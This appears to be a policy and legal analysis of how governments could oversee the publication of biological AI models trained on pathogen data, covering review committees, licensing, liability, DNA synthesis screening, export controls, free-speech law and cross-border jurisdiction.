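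China has a broader requirement. Since December 2023, its ethics review rules have required universities, research institutes and companies that do sensitive research in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee. A model of a human virus could plausibly fall under two of those fields. But the rules cover research ethics in general, and a committee used to questions of consent and privacy may not consider what someone outside the project could do with the model's weights.

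A university could start by adding one question to a form that researchers already fill in, asking whether they trained their model on measurements of what a pathogen does. A group that fine-tunes a model for laundry enzymes would answer no and face no further review. The five researchers would answer yes, and a reviewer would then have to find out how accurate the model is, whether it works for other viruses and whether anyone can already download an equivalent.

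A small laboratory's university probably has nobody who can assess the risks of its biological AI models. A biosafety committee would be at least as large as the laboratory, and few biosafety officers know how to evaluate a neural network. Local reviewers may also be reluctant to delay a colleague's paper. A national team that reviews models for many universities would be more independent and would see enough models to learn to recognize a worrying one.

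Such a team needn't cost much. The 38 models in Epoch AI's database that used GISAID's virus sequences came out over roughly a year and a half, or about 25 a year worldwide. If each assessment cost $20,000, which is a guess, assessing all of them would cost about $500,000 a year. That count leaves out pathogen models that use other data, but even four times as many assessments would cost only about $2 million a year. Laboratory tests would cost more, so the team would have to reserve them for the few cases that a desk review couldn't settle.

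### Registers and licences

Licensing can apply to people who take no public money. In the United States, anyone who possesses a pathogen or toxin on the federal select agent list must register with the government unless an exemption applies, whoever pays for the work. People with access must pass an FBI security check. Inspectors can visit the laboratory and compare its records with what is in the freezer.

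The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes similar controls for sensitive laboratory equipment. The government would verify buyers, approve purchases in advance, register owners and track later transfers. The paper also recommends licensed private auditors, but only for frontier AI models.

A register of open-weight models would be useful mainly before release. Tracking transfers works for a machine because it can only be in one place, but each download of a model creates another copy. The developer might file a page on the training data, the model's abilities and the release plan, then wait 30 days. During that time the regulator could ask for tests, suggest managed access or do nothing. A licence would be stricter, since the developer couldn't publish until the regulator approved.

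Giving 30 days' notice is a minor nuisance for the five researchers if they file while their paper is under review. A licence could be a serious obstacle, because if the regulator took six months to decide, a student might have to apply for jobs without her main result. A licence requirement is therefore easier to justify if it covers only a very small class of models, and the law should set a deadline for the regulator's decision.

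The law would also need a way to define that class. Training data is a better guide to danger than the amount of computation, and the law could use the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed if somebody defined them precisely enough. A register limited to models trained on data from the top two levels would leave out most of the field. The register should probably be confidential, like the tool names in the Global Risk Index.

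Volunteers with no legal organisation are the hardest to reach this way. The law could place the duty on whoever uploads the file, but the regulator would first have to notice the upload and identify the uploader. A hub could ask uploaders whether their model needs registration. That would alert people who hadn't heard of the rule, though anyone could give a false answer.

### Liability

Instead of checking models in advance, a state could make developers pay for harm that follows from carelessness. The American judge Learned Hand gave a famous test of carelessness in 1947, which in simplified form compares two amounts:

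a developer is careless if: cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

If a $20,000 assessment would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million, the expected saving is $1 million. A developer who skips the assessment therefore looks careless.

The threat of a lawsuit gives the laboratory far less reason to pay for an assessment, because nobody can collect more than the laboratory owns. If its assets are worth $500,000, the assessment saves it an expected 50 cents in damages. For a university that could pay $1 billion, the saving is $1,000, still much less than the assessment costs. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is unusually severe for pandemics because the harm could exceed almost any defendant's wealth.

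Insurance could help a little. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* notes that insurers can encourage safer practices through their prices and conditions. An insurer might charge less to a university that reviews pathogen models before release, giving it a reason to do these reviews every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. But insurers would struggle to set a price for an event that has never happened.

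Courts would also have to decide who caused the harm. NTI points out that the developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project and the laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them sees everything. If a stranger downloads the five researchers' model, fine-tunes it and combines it with other software, a victim's lawyer would have trouble proving that the harm would not have happened without the original weights. The AI lawsuits that NTI cites concern chatbots run by companies, which often have records of the conversations, while a developer of open weights has no such records.

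The European Union has exempted many of these developers from product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that gives away its model weights would often be exempt. A drug company that built the model into a product could still be liable for that product.

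### Checks on DNA orders

Synthesis screening places the duty on DNA suppliers, so it can work even when nobody knows which model produced a design. It covers designs from models that are already public, including models whose developers have disappeared or never heard of the rules. The other measures mostly affect models that nobody has released yet.

Under NSTM-6, a certified supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (DNA or RNA letters) or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will define the sequences of concern and test the software and suppliers by trying to evade their screening. New benchtop synthesisers must not run any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy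 takes full effect in October 2027.

The five researchers would find this easy to follow, since they would only need to pick a certified supplier when ordering DNA to test a prediction. The previous framework required more of customers. Rutgers, for instance, told its life scientists to ask their funding agencies which suppliers had declared compliance, and required vendors to pass the university's own risk assessment.

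Specialists gave the new policy qualified praise in comments that *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays from a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but he found some of its key terms vague and thought it would greatly increase the workload of institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She also worried about the benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace them but doesn't require it.

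The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier, including those that don't screen orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, explains that suppliers serving these customers have a financial reason not to screen. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that doesn't screen may win the sale. Gammack therefore asks Congress to regulate his industry.

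Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover every supplier whether or not the buyer has federal funding. California's AB 1864 would set similar rules within the state. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* describes an open letter from June 2026 in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with David Baker, asked for mandatory screening.

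Better models could make screening less reliable, because most of the current software looks for similarity to known pathogens and toxins. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose giving suppliers more to go on. Each design tool would record how it produced a sequence and sign the record with a key tied to the computer. The records would form a chain, because each one's digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from its contents) would also depend on the one before:

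fingerprint of record *n* = hash(record *n*, fingerprint of record *n* − 1)

Changing an old record would change its fingerprint and every later fingerprint, so a supplier could tell that someone had altered the history. The engineer working on laundry enzymes could send this history with her DNA order, and the supplier would see that she had started from a harmless enzyme.

Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They expect more trouble from the lack of an organisation to run the system, the uneven burden on researchers and the shortage of people to review the records. A five-person laboratory might spend weeks adding such logging to its software, while a large company could give the job to an engineer. People who run open models themselves could also remove the logging. Suppliers could ask for more evidence when a history is missing, but until logging became common, this would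 mostly inconvenience honest users of older tools.

### How four jurisdictions compare

None of the four jurisdictions below has a rule in force that specifically requires someone who publishes a biological AI model to assess its risks. They differ more in how they treat biological research and DNA orders.

| | Research funding and review | DNA orders | Could existing rules cover publishing a model? |
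|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal funders set conditions and require institutional review of some pathogen work | Binding for federal grantees from November 2026, in phases | Only weakly: the 2024 policy encouraged oversight of some models |
| European Union | Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, asks applicants about possible misuse | The proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory | Rarely: the AI Act's model duties cover general-purpose models |
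| United Kingdom | Major funders ask applicants to consider misuse | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Mainly through funders and universities |
| China | The state classifies biotechnology research by risk, and sensitive research needs ethics review | Buyers of certain listed equipment and biological agents must register | Possibly, if officials classify the work as high or medium risk |

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, gives officials the widest powers on paper. High- and medium-risk biotechnology research needs approval or an official filing, and only organisations legally established in China may carry it out. The law's definition of such research includes scientific work to understand or modify organisms, which could cover designing them on a computer. If officials read it that way, an unincorporated group of volunteers couldn't lawfully build a model in those categories.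 But officials may not apply the definition to software, and Chinese developers release many open models. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that this openness makes safeguards on models harder to use in China. It argues instead for an agreement between the two governments on synthesis screening, partly because China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers.

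The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025, and the proposal must still pass through the EU's legislative process. It would place screening duties on suppliers of synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers, regardless of who funded the customer. In that respect it resembles the American bills more than NSTM-6. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States have a commercial reason to meet them.

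Britain is funding research and technical help. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public funding. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports that OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab will work first on detecting outbreaks early and speeding up vaccines and treatments. It has no announced power over developers, and its mission doesn't mention reviewing their models.

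The lab could still become useful to these developers, because it plans to work with universities and hire specialists in both AI and biology, whom a small laboratory would need for an assessment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed that what is now the UK's AI Security Institute take on a related task: monitoring the risks of biological tools by regularly reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts. Either organisation could offer voluntary assessments without new legislation, but making them compulsory would require a law or a decision by funders.

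### What RAND and the Belfer Center recommend

In August 2026, two American reports recommended combining several kinds of protection. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) sets out nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, with steps such as safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive ones. A fourth expands the screening of products and customers. Three more aim to deter attacks through early warning, the ability to trace an attack to its source, and a fast response to outbreaks. The last two are monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs among companies and governments.

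Combining them makes sense because different attackers have different weaknesses. A lone attacker who can't get materials or information may give up. A state programme can often get round such obstacles, so RAND puts more weight on raising the costs of an attack and the chance of being caught. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* adds that several signals that look harmless separately can together form a worrying pattern. A DNA supplier doesn't know what its customer has bought elsewhere or asked a chatbot, so RAND wants a shared system for combining that information.

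Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, is particularly concerned about open biological tools and data from universities and research institutes. She told Axios that drug companies' tools are often proprietary, so access to them is already limited. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she recommends large public projects to produce the data that medicine needs, with tiered access to the datasets most vulnerable to misuse.

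Only some of these measures would affect the five researchers. Health agencies handle early warning and outbreak response, and the certified supplier does the DNA screening. Monitoring and managed access don't suit the researchers well, because they plan to release the weights and don't have the staff to run a server. They would need a national laboratory or a similar host to do that work.

Guerra's data proposal would require less of these developers. If they obtained their measurements from a public facility, they would apply for access once, and the facility could set the conditions for publishing a model before they trained it, so they would know from the start whether they could release the weights openly. The proposal would have much less effect if they took the measurements themselves or if the useful data was already public.

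*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is similarly broad. It makes separate recommendations for biological AI tools, biological data, general-purpose models and DNA synthesis. Much of the report concerns what a country should do if prevention fails, such as detecting an outbreak, finding its source and keeping essential industries running. The idea is that an attacker has less reason to try if the country can cope. These preparations require nothing from the five researchers and would also help against natural outbreaks. But they may not deter someone who mainly wants to kill people and doesn't care whether the country recovers.

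An appendix to the Belfer report collects legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, the two bills that NTI wants to merge, would regulate DNA suppliers, which are companies with customers, records and a business to protect. If Congress also wanted small laboratories to assess their riskiest models, it would have to provide a reviewer and pay for the review. Otherwise, the five researchers would have to either write the assessment themselves or keep the weights private, and a regulator would learn little in either case.

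## Do research exemptions and free-speech law stand in the way?

Research exemptions and free-speech law both limit what a government can require of scientists who publish biological AI models, but neither rules out every control. Governments wrote the exemptions and can narrow them. Constitutional protection for speech is much harder to change. In the United States, it would probably block a licensing requirement for biological models in general, though a requirement limited to a few clearly dangerous models might survive.

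The five researchers who want to post the weights of their virus model are a useful test here too.

### The American promise to leave basic research alone

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was getting military technology from universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, concluded that a good deal of technology had leaked but that open scientific communication had contributed little. In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

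The White House's 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Because this includes applied work, a model built to help vaccine developers can qualify. Under the directive, the products of such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded work at a university, the funding agency should classify it, and should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant.

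Classification would work badly for the five researchers because their students may not have security clearances and the university may have no secure computers. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which may not include a model that a professor trained with private money.

The directive, NSDD-189, is weaker than it first appears. It covers only federally funded research, and a president can replace it without asking Congress. It also allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a criticism from the time, found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that let the administration keep pressing for controls. The directive therefore wouldn't stop Congress from requiring a licence for certain models. Its main effect is to make it awkward for an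 agency to block publication on its own initiative without classifying the work.

### Three moments under the export rules

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover software and technical information as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. Whether an item subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

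While the five are still working on the model, an exclusion for fundamental research protects them. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the results from the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A doctoral student from China can therefore work on the weights without an export licence. But the exclusion covers only what comes out of the project. If a company lends the laboratory a proprietary model that is subject to the regulations, that model remains subject to them.

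Accepting limits on publication can end this protection. A sponsor may still check that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own confidential information, and may ask for a short delay to protect a patent. The regulation makes no similar allowance for a private funder's veto on safety grounds, so researchers who accepted one would bring their model under the export rules until the funder cleared it. BIS is more lenient about government review. Researchers who volunteer for it keep the protection if they follow the outcome, and federally funded work under compulsory review regains it once the researchers have met every condition and are free to publish.

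A different exclusion applies when a developer posts the weights. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, excludes unclassified technology and software from the export rules once anyone can obtain them and pass them on without restriction. Posting them on a public website is enough. The exclusion doesn't depend on how dangerous the file is, so it covers the virus model and the detergent engineer's enzyme model alike.

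There are two exceptions, for some encryption software and for certain files used to make guns. The gun exception covers a file that someone can feed straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm, its frame or its receiver. BIS could write a similar exception for biology, but the gun exception's wording would fit a DNA sequence ready for a benchtop synthesiser better than model weights, which someone must first use to generate a sequence.

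Whether a team needs a licence to share a model privately with a foreign partner depends on what the team plans to do later. If the partner is a co-author in Brazil and the two groups intend to release the weights with their paper, no licence is necessary. The regulation treats material sent to co-authors, journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research as already published, provided the sender intends it to become public if a journal accepts the work.

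If the five decide to keep the weights private, the weights become subject to the regulations. The laboratory then has to find out whether its model counts as technology for developing or producing a pathogen on the government's control list. If it does, the laboratory would need a licence to send it to some countries, but might not need one for close allies.

The export rules create an unfortunate incentive to release weights openly. A team that posts its weights for everyone has no export paperwork, but one that vets its users and forbids them to share the file has to consider the rules for every foreign recipient. Under the managed-access framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for NTI, only level 1 models clearly qualify as published, because the licences for higher levels restrict sharing. Providing access through an API avoids some of this burden, but a small laboratory may be unable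 to run one. BIS could remove much of the incentive by creating a standing exemption for managed-access schemes that meet agreed standards.

### The short-lived control on weights

In January 2025 the United States introduced its first export control on AI model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited biological weapons as one reason, giving the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could provide protocols and troubleshooting to people without expertise. That example and the control's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations both fit chatbots better than most biological models.

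A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. According to the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), BIS would presume approval for 17 friendly countries and Taiwan's inclusion among them was explicit, while applications for the rest of the world faced a presumption of denial. Published weights needed no licence at all, because published technology is outside the regulations. BIS also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the most advanced open one, so the threshold could rise:

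threshold for closed weights = the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model

If a company released an open model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. The exemption made sense because guarding a model does little good when anyone can download a stronger one. But it assumed that more computation means more capability, which is doubtful in biology, and it let whichever developer openly released the model trained with the most computation set the limit for everyone else.

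The rule was even looser for developers who built on an open model. They needed a licence only if their additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open model had used, whichever was higher. Even the minimum threshold is about eleven times the computation used to train Evo 2. BIS (2025) also said that nothing in its security guidelines for data centres applied to the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

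The control hardly operated, because the Commerce Department announced two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A year later, the congressional watchdog GAO decided that this announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The control stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Its replacement focuses on advanced chips and remote access to computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

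### The Dutch bird flu case

The Netherlands took a different view of publication. In 2011 Ron Fouchier and his colleagues at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam produced a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. They wanted to publish in *Science*. The Dutch government decided that sending the paper abroad would count as exporting technology related to a listed pathogen, so Fouchier needed a licence under the European Union's dual-use export rules. He applied under protest in April 2012 and soon received one. The paper came out that June.

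The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Erasmus argued that it didn't need a licence, but in September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. The judges read both exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons. They considered the research not purely basic because it had a practical aim. Earlier papers had described the methods, but Fouchier's team had combined them in new ways and obtained new results, so the paper went beyond what was already public.

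In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, essentially because Erasmus already had its licence. It did not decide whether a scientist needs government permission to publish, or how much practical purpose a project can have before it stops being basic research.

The American exclusions depend mainly on whether researchers intend to publish. The European ones, as the Haarlem court read them, depend on the purpose of the research and on whether the information is already public. For the five researchers in the United States, posting the weights takes the model out of the export rules. If they worked in Rotterdam, posting the weights might itself require a licence, and their wish to help vaccine developers could count against them.

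Dutch officials would still have to show that the model is technology for developing or producing a listed virus. That is easier to argue for a paper reporting how a team altered a virus than for software that scores mutations. The EU kept both exemptions when it rewrote its dual-use regulation in 2021, so a government could use the Haarlem reasoning again. But national authorities issue the licences, and an authority in another member state could read the exemptions more broadly.

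### How American courts came to treat code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. In the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software, courts first had to seriously consider whether that protection covers computer code.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the government's licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. They also found that the system lacked firm deadlines and proper court review. Their ruling was limited to source code,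 which people write and read, and did not cover all software. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never produced a decision. Lawyers can still cite the opinion for its reasoning, but courts don't have to follow it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000), still good law in the Sixth Circuit (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee), held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Officials had told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing the code, but would need a licence to export an electronic version. The court said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and sent the case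 back without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid.

The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), is the most useful to a government. The Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that code can be speech, but found that the law targeted the program's ability to make a computer unlock a disc, not any message it conveyed. The government therefore needed a less demanding justification. *Corley* is binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

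### Are weights expression, function or both?

The code for running a protein model is close to what Bernstein and Junger wrote, because a programmer can read it and learn how the model works. The model's weights are harder to classify, because nobody writes them and nobody can learn an idea by reading forty billion numbers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in a 2024 essay for Lawfare that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, largely because they control a machine and don't communicate with people. On that view, the five researchers express their ideas in the paper, and the weights are more like laboratory equipment.

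However, the weights also contain what the model learned about which mutations a virus tolerates. Other scientists can study the weights to see how the model reaches its predictions and to test the paper's claims. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about records of doctors' prescriptions, the Supreme Court described creating and spreading information as speech. That reasoning would probably protect a table of measured mutation effects. It would be odd if the same information lost all protection once a team compressed it into a model.

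Model weights are best treated as both expressive and functional, but more functional than expressive, because most people download a protein model to run it rather than to examine it. A court that followed *Corley* could give the publication of weights some protection and still let the government regulate what the weights enable a computer to do.

The classification determines how strong the government's reasons must be. If weights weren't speech at all, almost any rational purpose would do. If they are speech and the law restricts them because of their subject or message, a court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive way of achieving it. Few laws survive that test. If the law is aimed at something other than the message, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important purpose and a law that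 doesn't restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

A rule for models trained on pathogen data could face either strict or intermediate scrutiny. It singles out a subject, which suggests strict scrutiny. But the government's concern would be what people could do with the model rather than what it might lead them to believe, which suggests intermediate scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The justices gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security. They also assumed, without deciding, that the law raised a free-speech question.

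Recent rulings on AI have concerned what models produce, not their weights. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling has little authority because the parties later settled. A chatbot's words may also have a stronger claim to protection as speech than model weights, which are a file of numbers.

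Files for printing guns may be a closer comparison. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let the company Defense Distributed post such files while its lawsuit against the State Department continued. The majority didn't decide whether the files were speech. One of its reasons was that files posted during the case would stay online even if the government won, and the same is true of open weights.

### Licences before release and punishment afterwards

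American courts are much more hostile to a rule that requires permission to speak than to one that punishes harmful speech later. A licensing requirement can silence people whose work is harmless, and they may give up before a judge hears the case. The Supreme Court set out safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide quickly, and to keep a film off the screen it must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified. The court must also rule promptly. In 2002 the justices relaxed these safeguards for permit systems that don't depend on content, such as Chicago's for events in its parks, but they still expected clear standards and access to a judge.

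Even if a court blocks a dangerous publication, it may be unable to keep the information secret. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication printed similar information.

Punishing someone who knowingly helps a criminal is much easier to defend. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had used. The First Amendment did not bar the suit because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Few publishers would concede that, and the five researchers have no such intention.

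A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), similarly makes it a crime to distribute information about making or using weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, intending that someone use the information for a violent federal crime. It also prohibits giving the information to a person whom the sender knows is planning such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Prosecutors could argue that weights emailed to a known plotter are such information. Posting the same weights for vaccine research would not be a crime under this statute, even if the researchers realised that a stranger might misuse them.

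Punishment therefore doesn't cover the situation behind most of the concern about open models, in which the developer means well, the attacker may be anonymous, and nobody knows of a planned attack when the weights go online. Congress could punish developers who recklessly release a dangerous model, but the usual argument for punishing publication afterward instead of preventing it is weaker when the harm could be a pandemic and a prosecution wouldn't retrieve the weights.

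### A licence for high-risk models

Suppose Congress required anyone in the United States to get a licence from an agency before posting the weights of a model trained on data from the top two Biosecurity Data Levels, which cover traits such as transmissibility in viruses that threaten people. The agency would have to decide within 30 days, and the developer could post the weights if it didn't. It could refuse only if the model would give substantial help, beyond what public tools already offer, in making such a virus more dangerous. To enforce a refusal, it would have to go to court within a week and prove its case. The researchers could publish their paper and code whatever the agency decided, and could offer managed access to the model.

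The government's lawyers would rely on *Corley* to argue that the law regulates a working tool and that the five researchers remain free to explain everything they discovered. Preventing a pandemic is as compelling a purpose as a government can have. The law affects perhaps a few dozen models a year and delays most of them by a month or less. It also has the *Freedman* safeguards that the encryption rules lacked. The lawyers could add that a penalty after release would protect the public much less.

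The researchers' lawyers would call the licensing system a censorship board for science. They would ask for strict scrutiny because whether a model needs a licence depends on the subject of its training data. They would point out that the evidence of danger is still thin and that a reviewer's forecast of "substantial help" might be little more than a guess. Someone in another country could post an equivalent model the next day. Congress has not yet required every DNA supplier to screen its orders, which would be a more direct protection. A judge could reasonably ask why the government had restricted scientific publication before requiring that screening.

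The statute's chances in court would depend heavily on the evidence. If evaluators had shown that a particular class of models helped experts with a dangerous task, and that public tools didn't, a court using intermediate scrutiny could well uphold the law. With only today's evidence, the outcome under intermediate scrutiny is hard to predict, and the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. Either way, the exception for models no more useful than public tools is important because without it the government would be restricting publication for almost no gain in safety, as it would have by suppressing copies of AlphaFold 3 after Boltz-1 came out.

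Requiring a licence for every biological AI model would be much harder to defend. It would make the detergent engineer, and hundreds of other laboratories each year, wait for permission to share tools that threaten nobody. Agency staff would have to review so many harmless models that they would probably miss their own deadlines.

Requiring notice would be legally safer than requiring permission. If researchers had to file a short description but could publish the same day, there would be no prior restraint, although a court might still ask whether the government could compel the description. A 30-day wait would bring back some of the restraint, because researchers couldn't publish during that time. But a judge would probably tolerate a short, fixed delay more readily than an official's power to refuse.

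### How far grant conditions avoid the problem

Attaching conditions to research grants is easier than imposing a licence on everyone, because a laboratory can turn down the money. The government can also choose what to fund. If it funds a virus model on the condition that the team has an expert assess the model before release, the team accepts that duty when it takes the grant.

The Supreme Court has limited the government's power to attach conditions to funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may define the programme it funds, but it can't use the money to control what recipients say outside that programme. A condition that covered all model weights uploaded at a university, including those from privately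 funded work, would reach more models but be easier to challenge. Separating government-funded from privately funded work may be difficult, because the same student might train models for both on the same computer.

Courts can also strike down conditions on funded work on free-speech grounds. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington ruled for Stanford University, which had refused to let the National Institutes of Health approve the publication of preliminary findings from artificial heart research, because the restriction was vague and too broad. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, but the restriction closely resembled a safety veto over the release of model weights. In September 2025 another federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had violated Harvard's free-speech rights by cutting its research grants, and the government appealed. That case concerned retaliation rather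 than biosecurity, but it is likely to make universities more willing to fight conditions they consider political.

A funder would be in a stronger legal position if it required an assessment and left the decision to publish with the researchers. That would also fit better with NSDD-189 and would not make the model restricted technology under the export rules. For the few models that seem too dangerous to post, the funder could write managed access into the grant, so that the researchers knew the terms before they began.

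### Academic freedom in Europe

European law is more explicit both in protecting scientific research and in allowing governments to limit it. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint and that academic freedom be respected. A government may still restrict these rights by law if the restriction is necessary, proportionate and leaves their core intact. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects expression, allows restrictions for purposes such as national security, public safety and health. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with particular care but doesn't forbid them.

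The argument over a licence would therefore depend less on whether weights are speech than on whether the rule was proportionate. The 30-day deadline, the small number of models and the right to go before a judge would all help the government's case, and weak evidence of danger would hurt it as much as in America. Some national constitutions are stricter. Germany's guarantees freedom of research without listing grounds for restricting it, so a German government would have to justify a restriction by another constitutional value, such as its duty to protect life. A German court could probably accept that justification for a pandemic virus but would find it hard to accept for a laundry enzyme.

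## Which state can act when a model is built across borders?

Several states can usually act, but each controls only part of the project. A licensing law for high-risk models would be fairly easy to apply to the five researchers in the United States, because their university and computers are there too. But 29% of the models for which Epoch AI has data on organisations involve more than one country. To regulate a team spread across countries, a government needs both a legal basis for its rules and a person, company or machine within its reach.

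### Making rules and enforcing them

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report by European and Chinese legal scholars, divides jurisdiction into the power to make binding rules and the power to enforce them. A state can often make rules about acts abroad, provided it has a recognised connection with them.

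Suppose an Indian scientist living in Portugal uploads the weights of a virus model to a server in the United States, and a stranger uses the model to plan an attack on Japan. Portugal and the United States can both claim jurisdiction based on territory, since the upload began in one and ended in the other. India can claim it based on nationality, because states may regulate what their citizens do abroad. Japan could argue that the upload had substantial effects within its borders, or it could invoke the protective principle, which covers threats to a state's vital interests, such as national security.

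Effects are the weakest of these grounds. States widely accept them in competition law, but some lawyers question them elsewhere, and van Benthem and colleagues note that almost anything online can arguably affect almost everything else. Until the attack happened, Japan could point only to a risk. The protective principle fits a pandemic threat better, and China already uses it in its cybersecurity and data laws. But if every state could invoke it against any model a stranger might misuse, each developer would have to obey nearly 200 sets of rules. According to a teaching module from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, a state needs a "sufficient connection" to the offence to use such grounds.

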